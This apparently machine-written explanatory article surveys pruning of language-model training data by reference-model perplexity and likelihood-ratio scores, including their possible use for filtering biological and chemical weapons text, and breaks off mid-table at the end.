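# Data pruning by reference-model likelihood, and whether it can remove hazardous content

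## What it means for a model to predict a document well

Data pruning means discarding part of a text collection before training a language model on the rest. Developers have long done this with lists of banned words, rules about length and repetition, and classifiers that learn from labeled examples. In pruning by reference-model likelihood, the developer runs an existing language model over every document and keeps or discards each one according to how well the model predicted its words. Researchers worked on the method mainly to make training cheaper and the resulting models better. But the same score can also be used to filter out harmful content if the model that produces it has learned from harmful text. The question is whether such a filter could remove material on, say, biological weapons without also removing ordinary biology.

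### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the opening of a text, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model is trained on an enormous corpus, usually made up mostly of web pages. At each position, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens and trained their smaller models, with 124 million parameters each, on 33 billion tokens of web text. Predicting the next token in a biology paper takes some knowledge of biology as well as grammar, so a model learns facts as it learns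 to predict. Removing documents from the corpus might therefore remove knowledge from the model.

Scoring a document uses the same probabilities without the nudging. For a document of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually occur:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $\exp(L)$. Low loss and low perplexity both mean that the model predicted the text well.

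Suppose a document has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 2 bits for a probability of 0.25. The mean loss is (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.5 bits, and the perplexity is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.83. This means the model's uncertainty at each step was roughly equivalent to choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Marion and colleagues use natural logarithms, while *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) writes perplexity as 2 raised to the loss. The perplexity is the same either way, as long as the logarithm and the exponential share a base. In natural units the loss above is about 1.04, and $e^{1.04}$ is also about 2.83.

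Perplexity always rises when loss rises, so both rank documents in the same order. Both are also averages over a document's tokens, so a short passage can have little effect on them. For example, if a 1,000-token document has 980 tokens with a loss of 1 bit each and 20 with a loss of 10 bits each, its mean loss is 1.18 bits, compared with 1 bit if the model predicted those 20 tokens as well as the rest. Twenty tokens is about one sentence, which could be the only hazardous one in the document.

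### What makes text predictable

Repetition is the most obvious reason a model predicts a document well. A model that has seen a paragraph many times can predict it almost word for word. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) found that paragraphs repeated across pages made up 70% of the text in a snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of this was boilerplate such as navigation menus, cookie warnings and contact details. Some boilerplate remains after filtering. Marion and colleagues print nine short excerpts from their filtered web data to illustrate one of their rankings, and two contain the same terms-of-service clause about the ownership of "User Submissions".

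Formulaic genres are predictable even where no sentence repeats. Scientific papers and computer code follow strict conventions that a model can learn. Ankner and colleagues scored the Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with many specialist sources, and kept the half with the highest perplexity. The shares of the corpus from PubMed Central (a repository of biomedical papers), arXiv and GitHub each fell by at least a factor of three. Most of these texts were easy for the reference model to predict, although a layperson would call them difficult.

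The remaining influence is how closely a document resembles the scoring model's training data. Wenzek and colleagues scored web pages with models trained on Wikipedia and found that journalism and other well-written prose had low perplexity, while chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums had high perplexity. The comments and forum posts were valid text, but their vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's.

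### Three kinds of reference model

A reference model is a language model that developers use only to score training documents for a separate model, which they train later. Both the meaning of a low loss and the choice of which documents to throw away depend on the reference model's own training text.

| Reference model trained on | What low loss indicates | What developers usually discard |
|---|---|---|
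| A sample of the corpus itself | The document is easy | The low-loss end, sometimes the high-loss end as well |
| Clean text, such as Wikipedia | The document resembles clean text | The high-loss end |
| Harmful text | The document resembles harmful text | The low-loss end |

Ankner and colleagues used a corpus-trained reference model. They split a dataset at random, trained a model of 125 million parameters on one part, and used it to score the other. The separation matters because a model may predict a document well simply from having trained on it. Since the reference model has trained on the same mixture of text that it scores, they interpret its perplexity as a rough estimate of difficulty. Low-perplexity pruning discards the documents that the reference model predicts best, and the selection rate is the fraction of the corpus kept. At their best settings, they kept the hardest half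 of one corpus and the middle half of another, a selection rate of 50% in both cases. Low-perplexity pruning can improve the final model, since much of the easiest text is boilerplate.

Filters built on clean text are older and simpler. Wenzek and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia in 48 languages, using 5-gram models, which predict each token from the four before it. They sorted the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity and treated the highest part as the lowest quality, but kept it because some of it could be useful for particular applications. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes a French-English model, reused the French version of this scorer to filter scanned documents, where high perplexity tends to mean that the scanning software garbled the words. In several collections it kept only passages with a perplexity between 10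 and 1,000, which also removed a small amount of text at the low end. Removing only high-perplexity text is not always best. When Marion and colleagues used a Wikipedia-trained reference model on web text, they got their best result with it by keeping the middle 70% and dropping both ends.

A filter with a harm-trained reference model reverses the rule of a clean-text filter. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, trained a model solely on adult and harmful web pages, then treated documents with low perplexity as harmful and kept those with high perplexity. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried a related idea on text about weapons of mass destruction. They compared each document's perplexity under an ordinary model with its perplexity under a harm-trained reference model,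 which they call a canary model.

A perplexity figure is meaningful only if the reader knows which model produced it. A French passage with a perplexity of 12 under the Wikipedia-trained scorer passes the Lucie filter, but an English page with the same perplexity under the model of Jansen and colleagues counts as harmful because it falls below one of their cut-offs, 13.51.

An ordinary review article on influenza could be discarded under any of three reference models, but in no case because it was dangerous. A model trained on the corpus would probably predict it well, as it would most of PubMed Central. A model trained on Wikipedia might score it as poor text because of its jargon. A model trained on text about biological weapons would probably predict it rather well, because the two kinds of writing share many terms and phrases.

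### Hazardous text, look-alikes and filter errors

Hazardous technical text has technical content that would help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons. Benign look-alike text, such as the influenza review, shares its vocabulary, topic and style but is harmless. The border between them is not sharp. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale of hazard that runs from general biology, such as the role of mitochondria, through expert-level virology to a "cookbook for smallpox". Much of the text in the middle is dual-use, meaning that a vaccine researcher and an attacker could both want it.

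A filter can go wrong by missing harmful documents or by flagging harmless ones, so it takes two numbers to describe its errors. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

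Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a filter flags 2,000 documents, 800 of them hazardous. The filter's precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is about 0.53. If the developer removes every flagged document, 1,200 harmless documents are lost and 200 hazardous ones stay in the corpus.

F1 depends heavily on how common harmful text is in the test set. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same imaginary filter, with the same error rates, would still catch 800 of the hazardous documents but would wrongly flag only one or two of the harmless ones. Its precision would rise to almost 100% and its F1 to about 0.89. A high F1 on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter would work on a real corpus, where hazardous text is presumably rare.

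F1 also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but a developer may consider one worse than the other. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered a corpus for text related to biological threats, and deliberately removed too much in order to miss as little as possible.

### Testing what the model no longer knows

Precision and recall measure the filter, but the developer ultimately cares about the model trained on the filtered corpus. The usual way to evaluate that model is with two multiple-choice tests, one on the knowledge the filter should remove and one on the knowledge it should keep.

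The test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released as a set of 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of that knowledge instead. There is some evidence that the proxy works. Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after a procedure that removed much of this knowledge from the models.

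*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the companion test, MMLU. Its 15,908 four-choice questions come from practice exams and similar sources and cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The model reads each question, and its answer is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. These are the same next-token probabilities that produce the loss.

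Guessing gives 25% on either test, so only the part of a score above 25% is informative. If pruning lowers a model's WMDP score from 50% to 40%, it has removed 10 of the 25 points above guessing, or 40% of what the test could detect. If the model scored near 25% before pruning, the test can't detect a loss, which limits experiments with small models.

A score above 25% need not reflect knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They also found that three language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 biology questions from the choices alone, so they reported results on the other 868. Some of the 405 are still useful, because a model can sometimes work out from the choices what the question must have been, which takes some understanding. *BenchMarker (2026)*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests,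 separates these cases from shallow tricks. O'Brien and colleagues also tested 1,076 of the biology questions in a stricter format, which hides the list of choices from the model and compares the perplexity of each answer, measured separately and corrected for length.

Another problem is that the biology and cybersecurity documents supplied with WMDP to represent hazardous material may not contain the answers to its questions. *SHRED* (2026), which presents a method for making trained models forget, searched those documents for keywords from the correct answers. It found matches for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and some matches were accidental. For example, a question about Windows passwords matched on "special" only because "specially" appeared in a document about attacks on Android graphics memory. A filter could therefore remove every document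 that resembles the cybersecurity collection and still leave many of the cybersecurity questions answerable.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also treat WMDP as a measure of factual knowledge, and note that real assistance may also require other abilities, such as using tools.

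But a steady MMLU average can hide a large drop in accuracy on one subject. Li and colleagues' forgetting procedure lowered one model's overall MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%, yet its accuracy on virology dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues therefore report the chemistry and biology questions separately. O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into 53 subjects outside biology and a set of high-school and college biology questions. They left virology out of both because it overlaps with WMDP. This is a sensible way to keep the two measurements separate, but virology is also where harmless text that resembles hazardous text is most common, so a filter that discarded every harmless virology review might barely change either score.

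## Discarding the easiest text and what it does to model quality

Most experiments on low-perplexity pruning measure its effect on the final model's general quality. These results matter for hazard filtering because developers will more readily adopt a filter that improves the model, or at least doesn't damage it.

### The procedure

Ankner and colleagues set out the method as a short algorithm:

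1. Split the corpus at random into two parts.
2. Train a small reference model from scratch on one part, with ordinary next-token prediction.
3. Run the reference model over every document in the other part and record each document's perplexity.
4. Rank the documents by perplexity and keep one band of the ranking. At a selection rate of $r$, the low band runs from the bottom up to the fraction $r$, the middle band from $0.5 - r/2$ to $0.5 + r/2$, and the high band from $1 - r$ to the top.
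5. Train the final model from scratch on the documents in that band.

With $r = 0.5$, for example, the middle band is everything between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Keeping the middle or high band discards the easiest text. Keeping the low band retains it, and researchers include that option mainly as a comparison.

What counts as a document varies. Marion and colleagues join all their web pages end to end and cut the result into pieces of 2,048 tokens, so a piece can start in one page and end in another.

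### What the scoring costs

By a common approximation, training a model with $M$ parameters takes $6M$ arithmetic operations per token. About $2M$ of these compute the prediction, and the other $4M$ determine how to adjust the parameters. Scoring needs only the prediction, so it takes about a third as much computation per token as training the same model.

Applied to the largest setting that Ankner and colleagues tried, and assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, the approximation gives these figures:

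| Step | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the reference model | 125 million | 26 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Score the documents | 125 million | 120 billion | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Train the final model on the kept half | 3 billion | 60 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |

Pruning therefore adds about 5% to the compute needed for the final run. For the 1-billion-parameter model, which trained on about 26 billion tokens, it adds about 20%, because the reference model takes the same compute but the final run is much smaller. For a final model of 100 billion parameters, scoring with this reference model would add less than 0.1%.

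The computation this method requires is a greater burden for small projects. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, repeated the method on a corpus of only 6 billion tokens and needed 216 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). Training the 137-million-parameter reference model took 160 of those hours, and scoring took 56.

Pruning also requires more text. A developer who wants to train on 60 billion tokens at a selection rate of 50% needs 120 billion to choose from, plus the reference model's training data.

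### Early results on web text

Marion and colleagues made an early and broad comparison. They took 7.6 billion tokens from a May 2022 snapshot of Common Crawl, which they had already filtered for repetitive, explicit and toxic pages. They scored the text with reference models of 124 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They then kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of it from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model for each combination. They judged the models mainly by perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot.

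Keeping the easiest text gave the worst models. The results were even worse with larger reference models, presumably because they were better at finding the easy text. The best results came from keeping text in the middle of the 52-billion-parameter reference model's ranking. Keeping the middle 50% improved test perplexity by 0.97% over training on everything, and keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. These gains are small, but they show that the discarded text contributed very little.

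Marion and colleagues also tried two more elaborate scores:

- **EL2N** measures how far the model's whole predicted distribution is from the correct answer. At each position it takes the vector of predicted probabilities, subtracts a vector with a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, and takes the length of the difference. The score is the average over positions.
- **The memorization score** comes from giving the model 32 tokens of a text and letting it continue for another 32. The score is the fraction of those 32 that match the original exactly.

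With half the data kept, the best perplexity-pruned model beat the best EL2N model by 1.33% and the best memorization model by 1.77%. EL2N and memorization are more elaborate scores than perplexity, but neither did much better than discarding text at random.

That ranking holds for test perplexity and less clearly for other measures. Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models on GLUE, a set of language-classification tasks. On the sentiment task, the model trained on the half of the data kept by EL2N scored 79.17%, and the one trained on the half kept by perplexity scored 78.01%, compared with 78.15% for no pruning. No method was best on every task, and random pruning improved scores on some.

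The experiment also left it unclear whether the method was practical. Scoring 7.6 billion tokens with a 52-billion-parameter model takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, some 30 times as many as training the 124-million-parameter model that benefited. A 124-million-parameter scorer takes much less compute, but the best model trained on data pruned by the larger scorer was 2.2% better than the best one trained on data pruned by the smaller. Since the gain over no pruning was only 0.97%, this implies that pruning with the smaller scorer made the final model slightly worse than not pruning.

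A reference model that had completed about 55% of its training worked roughly as well as a finished one, which reduces the compute needed, but one stopped at 14% was of little use. Training the small reference model on Wikipedia instead of Common Crawl improved the best result by 0.69%.

When Marion and colleagues trained a larger final model, with 1.5 billion parameters, pruning with the largest scorer improved test perplexity by up to 1.5%. But random pruning could also beat the unpruned run at this size. It is hard to see why discarding random text would help, so differences of about 1% deserve some suspicion.

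### Small reference models and question-answering tasks

Ankner and colleagues (ICLR 2025) asked whether a small reference model could work after all if researchers judged the final model by what it can do. They trained final models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, using the same small reference model for both, and tested them on 33 question-answering tasks in five categories. One of these categories, "world knowledge", includes MMLU.

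They report accuracy relative to guessing. If a model scores $a_m$ and random guessing would score $a_r$, the normalized accuracy is

$$a_n = \frac{a_m - a_r}{1 - a_r}$$

A model that gets 40% on four-choice questions has a normalized accuracy of 20%. The averages are low because the models are small and many of the tasks are hard for them.

They ran everything on two corpora. The Pile draws on 22 kinds of source, and general web scrapes make up only 15.61% of it. Dolma takes 81.31% of its text from Common Crawl. With the 1-billion-parameter model and a selection rate of 50%, the average scores were:

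| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Easiest half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Hardest half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Keeping the easiest half was the worst choice on both corpora, which agrees with the earlier web results. But the best band differed between the two. Keeping the middle half worked best on Dolma but did slightly worse than no pruning on the Pile.

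The amount of text kept mattered less than the difficulty range it came from. On the Pile, keeping the hardest 25%, 50% and 75% gave average scores of 15.74, 15.62 and 14.28. On Dolma, keeping the middle 25%, 50% and 75% gave 14.85, 15.35 and 14.82. All six models scored higher than the model trained on unpruned data.

Ankner and colleagues chose the bands with the 1-billion-parameter model and then applied them to the larger one. On Dolma the 3-billion-parameter model's average rose only from 19.20 to 19.79. On the Pile it rose by about two points:

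| Task category (3B model, the Pile) | Everything | Hardest half |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 21.82 | 25.80 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 13.09 | 16.24 |
| Language understanding | 39.08 | 43.32 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 4.88 | 2.91 |
| Reading comprehension | 14.28 | 15.07 |
| Average | 18.63 | 20.67 |

Pruning also saved training time. On the Pile, the pruned 3-billion-parameter model reached the unpruned model's final average in about 31% fewer steps (a factor of 1.45), with an overhead of about 5% for training the reference model and scoring the text. On Dolma, the saving was about 12%. The 1-billion-parameter models saved 22 to 24%, but the overhead would almost cancel that saving unless the developer reused the scores.

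### The skill that got worse

Scores on symbolic problem solving, which includes arithmetic and following formal rules, fell by about 40% in the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. On Dolma they fell from 4.40 to 3.30. The drop could be due to chance, because scores this close to guessing are noisy and Ankner and colleagues ran each experiment only twice.

Seo and colleagues independently found the same thing, starting from higher scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the middle half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma. Its average score rose from 5.78 to 8.22, but its symbolic problem-solving score fell from 13.22 to 7.91, again about 40%. The symbolic score of a 137-million-parameter model fell similarly, from 12.83 to 7.84. Seo and colleagues were promoting a rival filter based on token frequencies, but it also lowered the symbolic score somewhat.

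Their explanation is that perplexity pruning removes small but valuable amounts of unusual text, such as mathematics and code. This fits the drop in code and scientific papers that Ankner and colleagues saw in the pruned Pile. Neither group tested the explanation directly, for instance by restoring the code and retraining. Still, this is the best evidence in this line of work that likelihood-based pruning can lower one ability while average performance rises.

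### Test perplexity can point the wrong way

On both corpora, the pruned models were better at the tasks but worse at predicting ordinary text from the corpus. For the 1-billion-parameter model on the Pile, perplexity on a held-out sample rose from 7.83 to 8.51, while the task average rose from 13.73 to 15.62. On Dolma, perplexity rose from 13.53 to 14.33, while the average rose from 13.84 to 15.35.

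This happens because the held-out sample still contains the kinds of text that pruning removed from training, so the pruned model is tested on text it was barely trained on. Ankner and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge pruning by how well the resulting models perform on tasks.

The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement about small reference models. A 124-million-parameter scorer looked useless when Marion and colleagues measured held-out perplexity, but one of almost the same size looked good when another group measured question answering. The two groups also used different corpora and final models, so the measure may not be the whole explanation.

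### Why discarding easy text can help

A training run uses a fixed number of tokens, so a document that teaches the model little takes the place of one that could have taught it more. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the training signal on that token's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) is proportional to $1 - p$. At a probability of 0.95, $1 - p$ is 0.05, and at 0.1 it is 0.9, but both tokens take the same amount of computation.

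Kim and Baek (2024), in *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models*, make the same point in terms of compression. A model's loss on a text, measured with base-2 logarithms, is roughly the number of bits per token needed to store the text when the model is available to help decode it. Low-loss text compresses well because it contains little that the model couldn't predict. Kim and Baek add that redundant text, besides wasting space, may harm a model by biasing it, much as duplicate documents do.

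Their experiments give the idea modest support. They trained 125-million-parameter models on up to 3 billion tokens of cleaned web text. Discarding the 40% of text with the lowest perplexity improved the final model's perplexity on one outside test set from 90.23 to 84.19. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, discarding the lowest 10% improved it from 52.23 to 50.59, but discarding the lowest 30% worsened it to 53.46. Discarding a random 10% also improved it slightly, to 51.56.

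Some text is hard to predict because it is noise, so the hardest text isn't always the best to train on. No amount of training on random characters makes the next random string easier to predict. The high end of a perplexity ranking therefore mixes demanding text with garbled pages, broken tables and other noise. Which perplexity band works best should depend on how much of each the corpus contains.

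This would account for the difference between the two corpora. Dolma is mostly web text, so its highest-perplexity text probably includes a lot of junk, and cutting both ends makes sense. The Pile's makers chose most of its sources by hand. Its lowest-perplexity text is full of code and formulaic papers, so keeping the hardest half shifts the mixture toward general web pages, which may be closer to the content of the 33 tasks. The distributions of log-perplexity also differ in shape, with a single symmetric hump for Dolma and several uneven ones for the Pile.

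These explanations all came after the results. Ankner and colleagues say they have no theory that predicts the right band for a new corpus, so a developer has to try the bands on a small model and hope that the best one is also best for a larger model, as it was from 1 to 3 billion parameters.

### Whether the advantage survives at scale

The same paper contains two early signs that the advantage has limits. The first comes from longer training. The main experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Developers often train small models for much longer, because small models are cheaper to run. Ankner and colleagues expected better data to matter more in long runs, so they trained 1-billion-parameter models for five times as long. The gain from pruning fell only slightly on the Pile, from 1.89 to 1.74 points, but on Dolma it fell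 from 1.51 to 0.84.

When there isn't enough text to fill the training run, the model has to repeat documents, and pruning half of them doubles the number of passes over the rest. Pruning still helped when the run needed two passes over the full corpus, or four over the half that was kept, but the benefit disappeared with more repetition than that.

Later work with other filters has examined much wider ranges of computation. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the researchers ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 3, 10, 30 or 100%. The best share to keep rose with the number of operations $C$ in the training run, roughly as

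$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

where $F$ is a percentage. Each tenfold increase in computation raises the share by a factor of about 1.8. In practice the best of the four options went from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to 30% at $10^{23}$. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100%, or no filtering, at about $4 \times 10^{25}$, but the researchers warn that the curve may bend before then.

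*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) did not find this trend in similar experiments with a quality classifier, across several model sizes and training lengths. After allowing for noise, the researchers saw no clear relation between computation and the best share of data to keep. They suspect that the other result depends on extrapolation, and the models used to fit that result's scaling curves did stop at about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

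In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with enough computation should filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from raw Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Three used a single rule each: keeping English pages, removing pages that repeat themselves, or requiring a few common English words. The other two reproduced the full RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline pipelines, which kept 13% and 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, going over the text as many times as was useful.

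Raw text went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on raw text as on most of the filtered versions, but from 330 million parameters upward, raw text overtook all five filtered versions after enough training. It still did better when Mohri and colleagues increased DCLM-Baseline from about 14 million tokens to 100 million to check whether that version had fallen behind only because it ran out of text.

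Large models also tolerate deliberately corrupted text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with randomly ordered words to a clean pool, and at 330 million parameters, after long training, most of the mixtures produced better models than the clean pool alone. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", which may be enough to learn from. Their explanation is that a large model has room to handle junk in components that don't interfere with the rest, while a small model does not. They expect false statements in otherwise normal prose to be more damaging, but found few of them. Their search of Common Crawl found an average of 2.67 documents that supported the right answer to a question from MMLU's college biology section and 0.17 that contradicted it.

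With a web-scale pool, this would take far more computation than current training runs use. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after roughly one pass with a pool of 670 million tokens, but it took about ten passes with a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these crossing points to a full Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens under two different assumptions about how developers would train, and both gave about $10^{30}$ operations. They estimate that the largest current training runs use about $5 \times 10^{26}$, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030.

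None of the five filters uses perplexity, so this is only indirect evidence about low-perplexity pruning. The nearest equivalent is the rule against repetitive pages, since repetition is a major cause of low perplexity. It did poorly, and at every level of computation at least two of the other datasets beat the dataset it produced. Mohri and colleagues measured success mainly by loss on held-out text, which can mislead. But their test sets were cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic articles, so the measure shouldn't have favored the model trained on raw text. Their results on ordinary benchmarks were noisier but pointed roughly the same way.

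Filtering probably still improves model quality today, though developers may want to filter less aggressively as training runs grow. If the trend continues, filtering will no longer improve general performance, and developers will have to justify removing hazardous documents on safety grounds alone.

### Perplexity cut-offs in current pipelines

Two recent projects that use perplexity in practice start from a model someone else pretrained, and each removes only low-perplexity text amounting to far less than half of its data.

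Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SynthCoder*, trained two existing code models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to fill in missing pieces of a program. They discarded the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. They reasoned that the model would probably complete the easiest examples correctly without more training, while the hardest ones contain more errors. They cite Ankner and colleagues for the idea, but they score the examples with the same model they go on to train. Low perplexity therefore means "already learned by this model", and they had to build a separate filtered dataset for each model. They credit their results mainly to better choices of which code to hide, so the value of the perplexity cut on its own is unknown.

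Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, instead kept low-perplexity text on purpose. They used about 100 billion tokens to turn Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models, into specialists in Chinese law. They scored each document with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and dropped those with a perplexity above 30, which they found were often noisy or far from the kind of text they wanted.

A model that trains heavily on new material tends to forget some of what it knew, and the usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data. Developers of open models rarely release that data, so Li, Chen and colleagues substituted low-perplexity text, which is likely to resemble it. In a preliminary trial, they divided 10 billion tokens of legal text by perplexity and trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on it in different orders. Stretches of training on only high-perplexity text caused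 lasting damage to the model's predictions on Chinese Wikipedia.

The full-size runs therefore begin almost entirely with easy text. The sampling formula multiplies the weight of the lowest-perplexity group by $e^{5(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the current learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) divided by its peak. At the start, $\alpha$ is close to 0, so the multiplier is about 148 and this group makes up about 97% of what the model trains on. When the learning rate peaks, the multiplier is 1 and the group's share has settled at 20%.

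## Comparing the losses of two models

A model's loss on a text reflects both the text's general difficulty and its similarity to the model's training data. A filter that relies on one harm-trained reference model can therefore mistake easy text, such as a cookie notice, for harmful text. *ICLHerd* (2026), which proposes another way to choose training data, raises a similar objection to using loss to select for quality, arguing that loss measures only difficulty and that a useful example can be easy or hard.

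One remedy is to score each document with a second model and subtract. Here are invented losses, in natural units, for three documents:

| Document | General model | Harm-trained model | General minus harm-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Instructions for making a nerve agent | 2.7 | 2.0 | +0.7 |
| Poem | 4.1 | 4.3 | −0.2 |

A likelihood-ratio score is one model's loss on a document minus another model's loss on the same document. Each loss is roughly the sum of a general difficulty, which both models share, and a part that depends on what the model was trained on. Subtraction cancels the shared part. The cookie notice looks like the most harmful of the three texts if we use only the harm-trained model's loss. The difference in losses ranks the nerve-agent instructions first, because they are the only text that the harm-trained model predicts better than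 the general model does.

### Cross-entropy difference

This idea is older than today's large language models. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted text for language models that would support tasks such as machine translation. They had 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings and looked for more text like it in Gigaword, a general collection of 3.4 billion tokens. They gave each Gigaword sentence $s$ the score

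$$H_I(s) - H_N(s)$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy per word, which is the same quantity as loss. $H_I$ comes from a model trained on the parliamentary text, and $H_N$ from one trained on a random sample of Gigaword. The order of subtraction is the reverse of the table's, so a low score marks a relevant sentence. They kept the sentences below a threshold, trained a new model on them, and measured its perplexity on 2,000 unseen sentences from the Parliament.

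| Selection method | Share of Gigaword kept | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 135 |
| Loss under the parliamentary model alone | 36% | 124 |
| Klakow's method | 21% | 111 |
| Cross-entropy difference | under 7% | 101 |

Klakow's method, from 2000, scores each sentence by how much worse a simple word-frequency model would predict the parliamentary text if that sentence were missing from its training data. Compared with the second row, adding the general model improved the result much more than using the parliamentary model alone, with less than a fifth as much text. Moore and Lewis didn't test whether translations improved, but their method became popular. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) treats it as the standard that a new method has to beat.

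### Reducible holdout loss

Both of those models are fixed before selection starts. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) replaced the general model with the model in training, so the choice of examples changes as that model learns. They wanted the example that would most improve the model's predictions on a holdout set, meaning data from the same source that the model does not train on. Training on every candidate to measure its effect would take far too much compute, but Bayes' rule gives a way to avoid this.

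Let $D$ be the data the model has seen so far, $H$ the holdout set and $x$ a candidate example. Then

$$\log P(H \mid D, x) = \log P(x \mid D, H) - \log P(x \mid D) + \log P(H \mid D)$$

The left side is what the developer wants to maximize: the probability of the holdout data after training on $x$. The last term on the right is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. What remains is the loss on $x$ of a model that has seen only $D$, minus the loss on $x$ of a model that has also seen the holdout set. (With text, this equates average losses with total log-probabilities, which is safe if all the pieces have the same length.)

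The second model would still need retraining after every step, so Mindermann and colleagues train it once, on the holdout set alone. The score becomes

$$L(x; D) - L(x; H)$$

The second term is the irreducible holdout loss, and the whole difference is the reducible holdout loss, or RHO-LOSS. At each step, the algorithm draws a large random batch, scores every example in it, and trains on the highest-scoring tenth.

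| Kind of example | Current model's loss | Holdout model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: already learned | Low | Usually low | Small |
| Noisy: wrong or ambiguous label | High | High | Small |
| Irrelevant: unlike the holdout data | High | High | Small |
| Learnable but not yet learned | High | Low | Large |

Selecting examples with high loss would avoid those the model has already learned, but not mislabeled or irrelevant ones. A mislabeled photograph has a high loss however long training continues, and its loss is also high under a holdout model that has seen plenty of correctly labeled photographs. An irrelevant example has a high loss under the holdout model because that model's training data contained few examples like it.

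The derivation is exact, but the method uses ordinary training instead of full Bayesian inference, never updates the holdout model, and often makes that model very small. Mindermann and colleagues checked how much these shortcuts changed the ranking of examples on a set of handwritten digits. With all of them in place, the rank correlation with the closest approximation to the exact method that they could compute was 0.51. Part of the gap arose because models trained on different examples diverge, but the practical method only loosely follows the theory.

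It worked well anyway. Their main test was Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from the web with many wrong labels. Averaged over several model designs, RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of random selection in one-eighteenth as many training steps, and its final accuracy was about 2 points higher. For one of these designs it also used 2.7 times less computation, including the cost of training the holdout model. The results for that design also show why both losses are needed:

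| Selection rule on Clothing-1M | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
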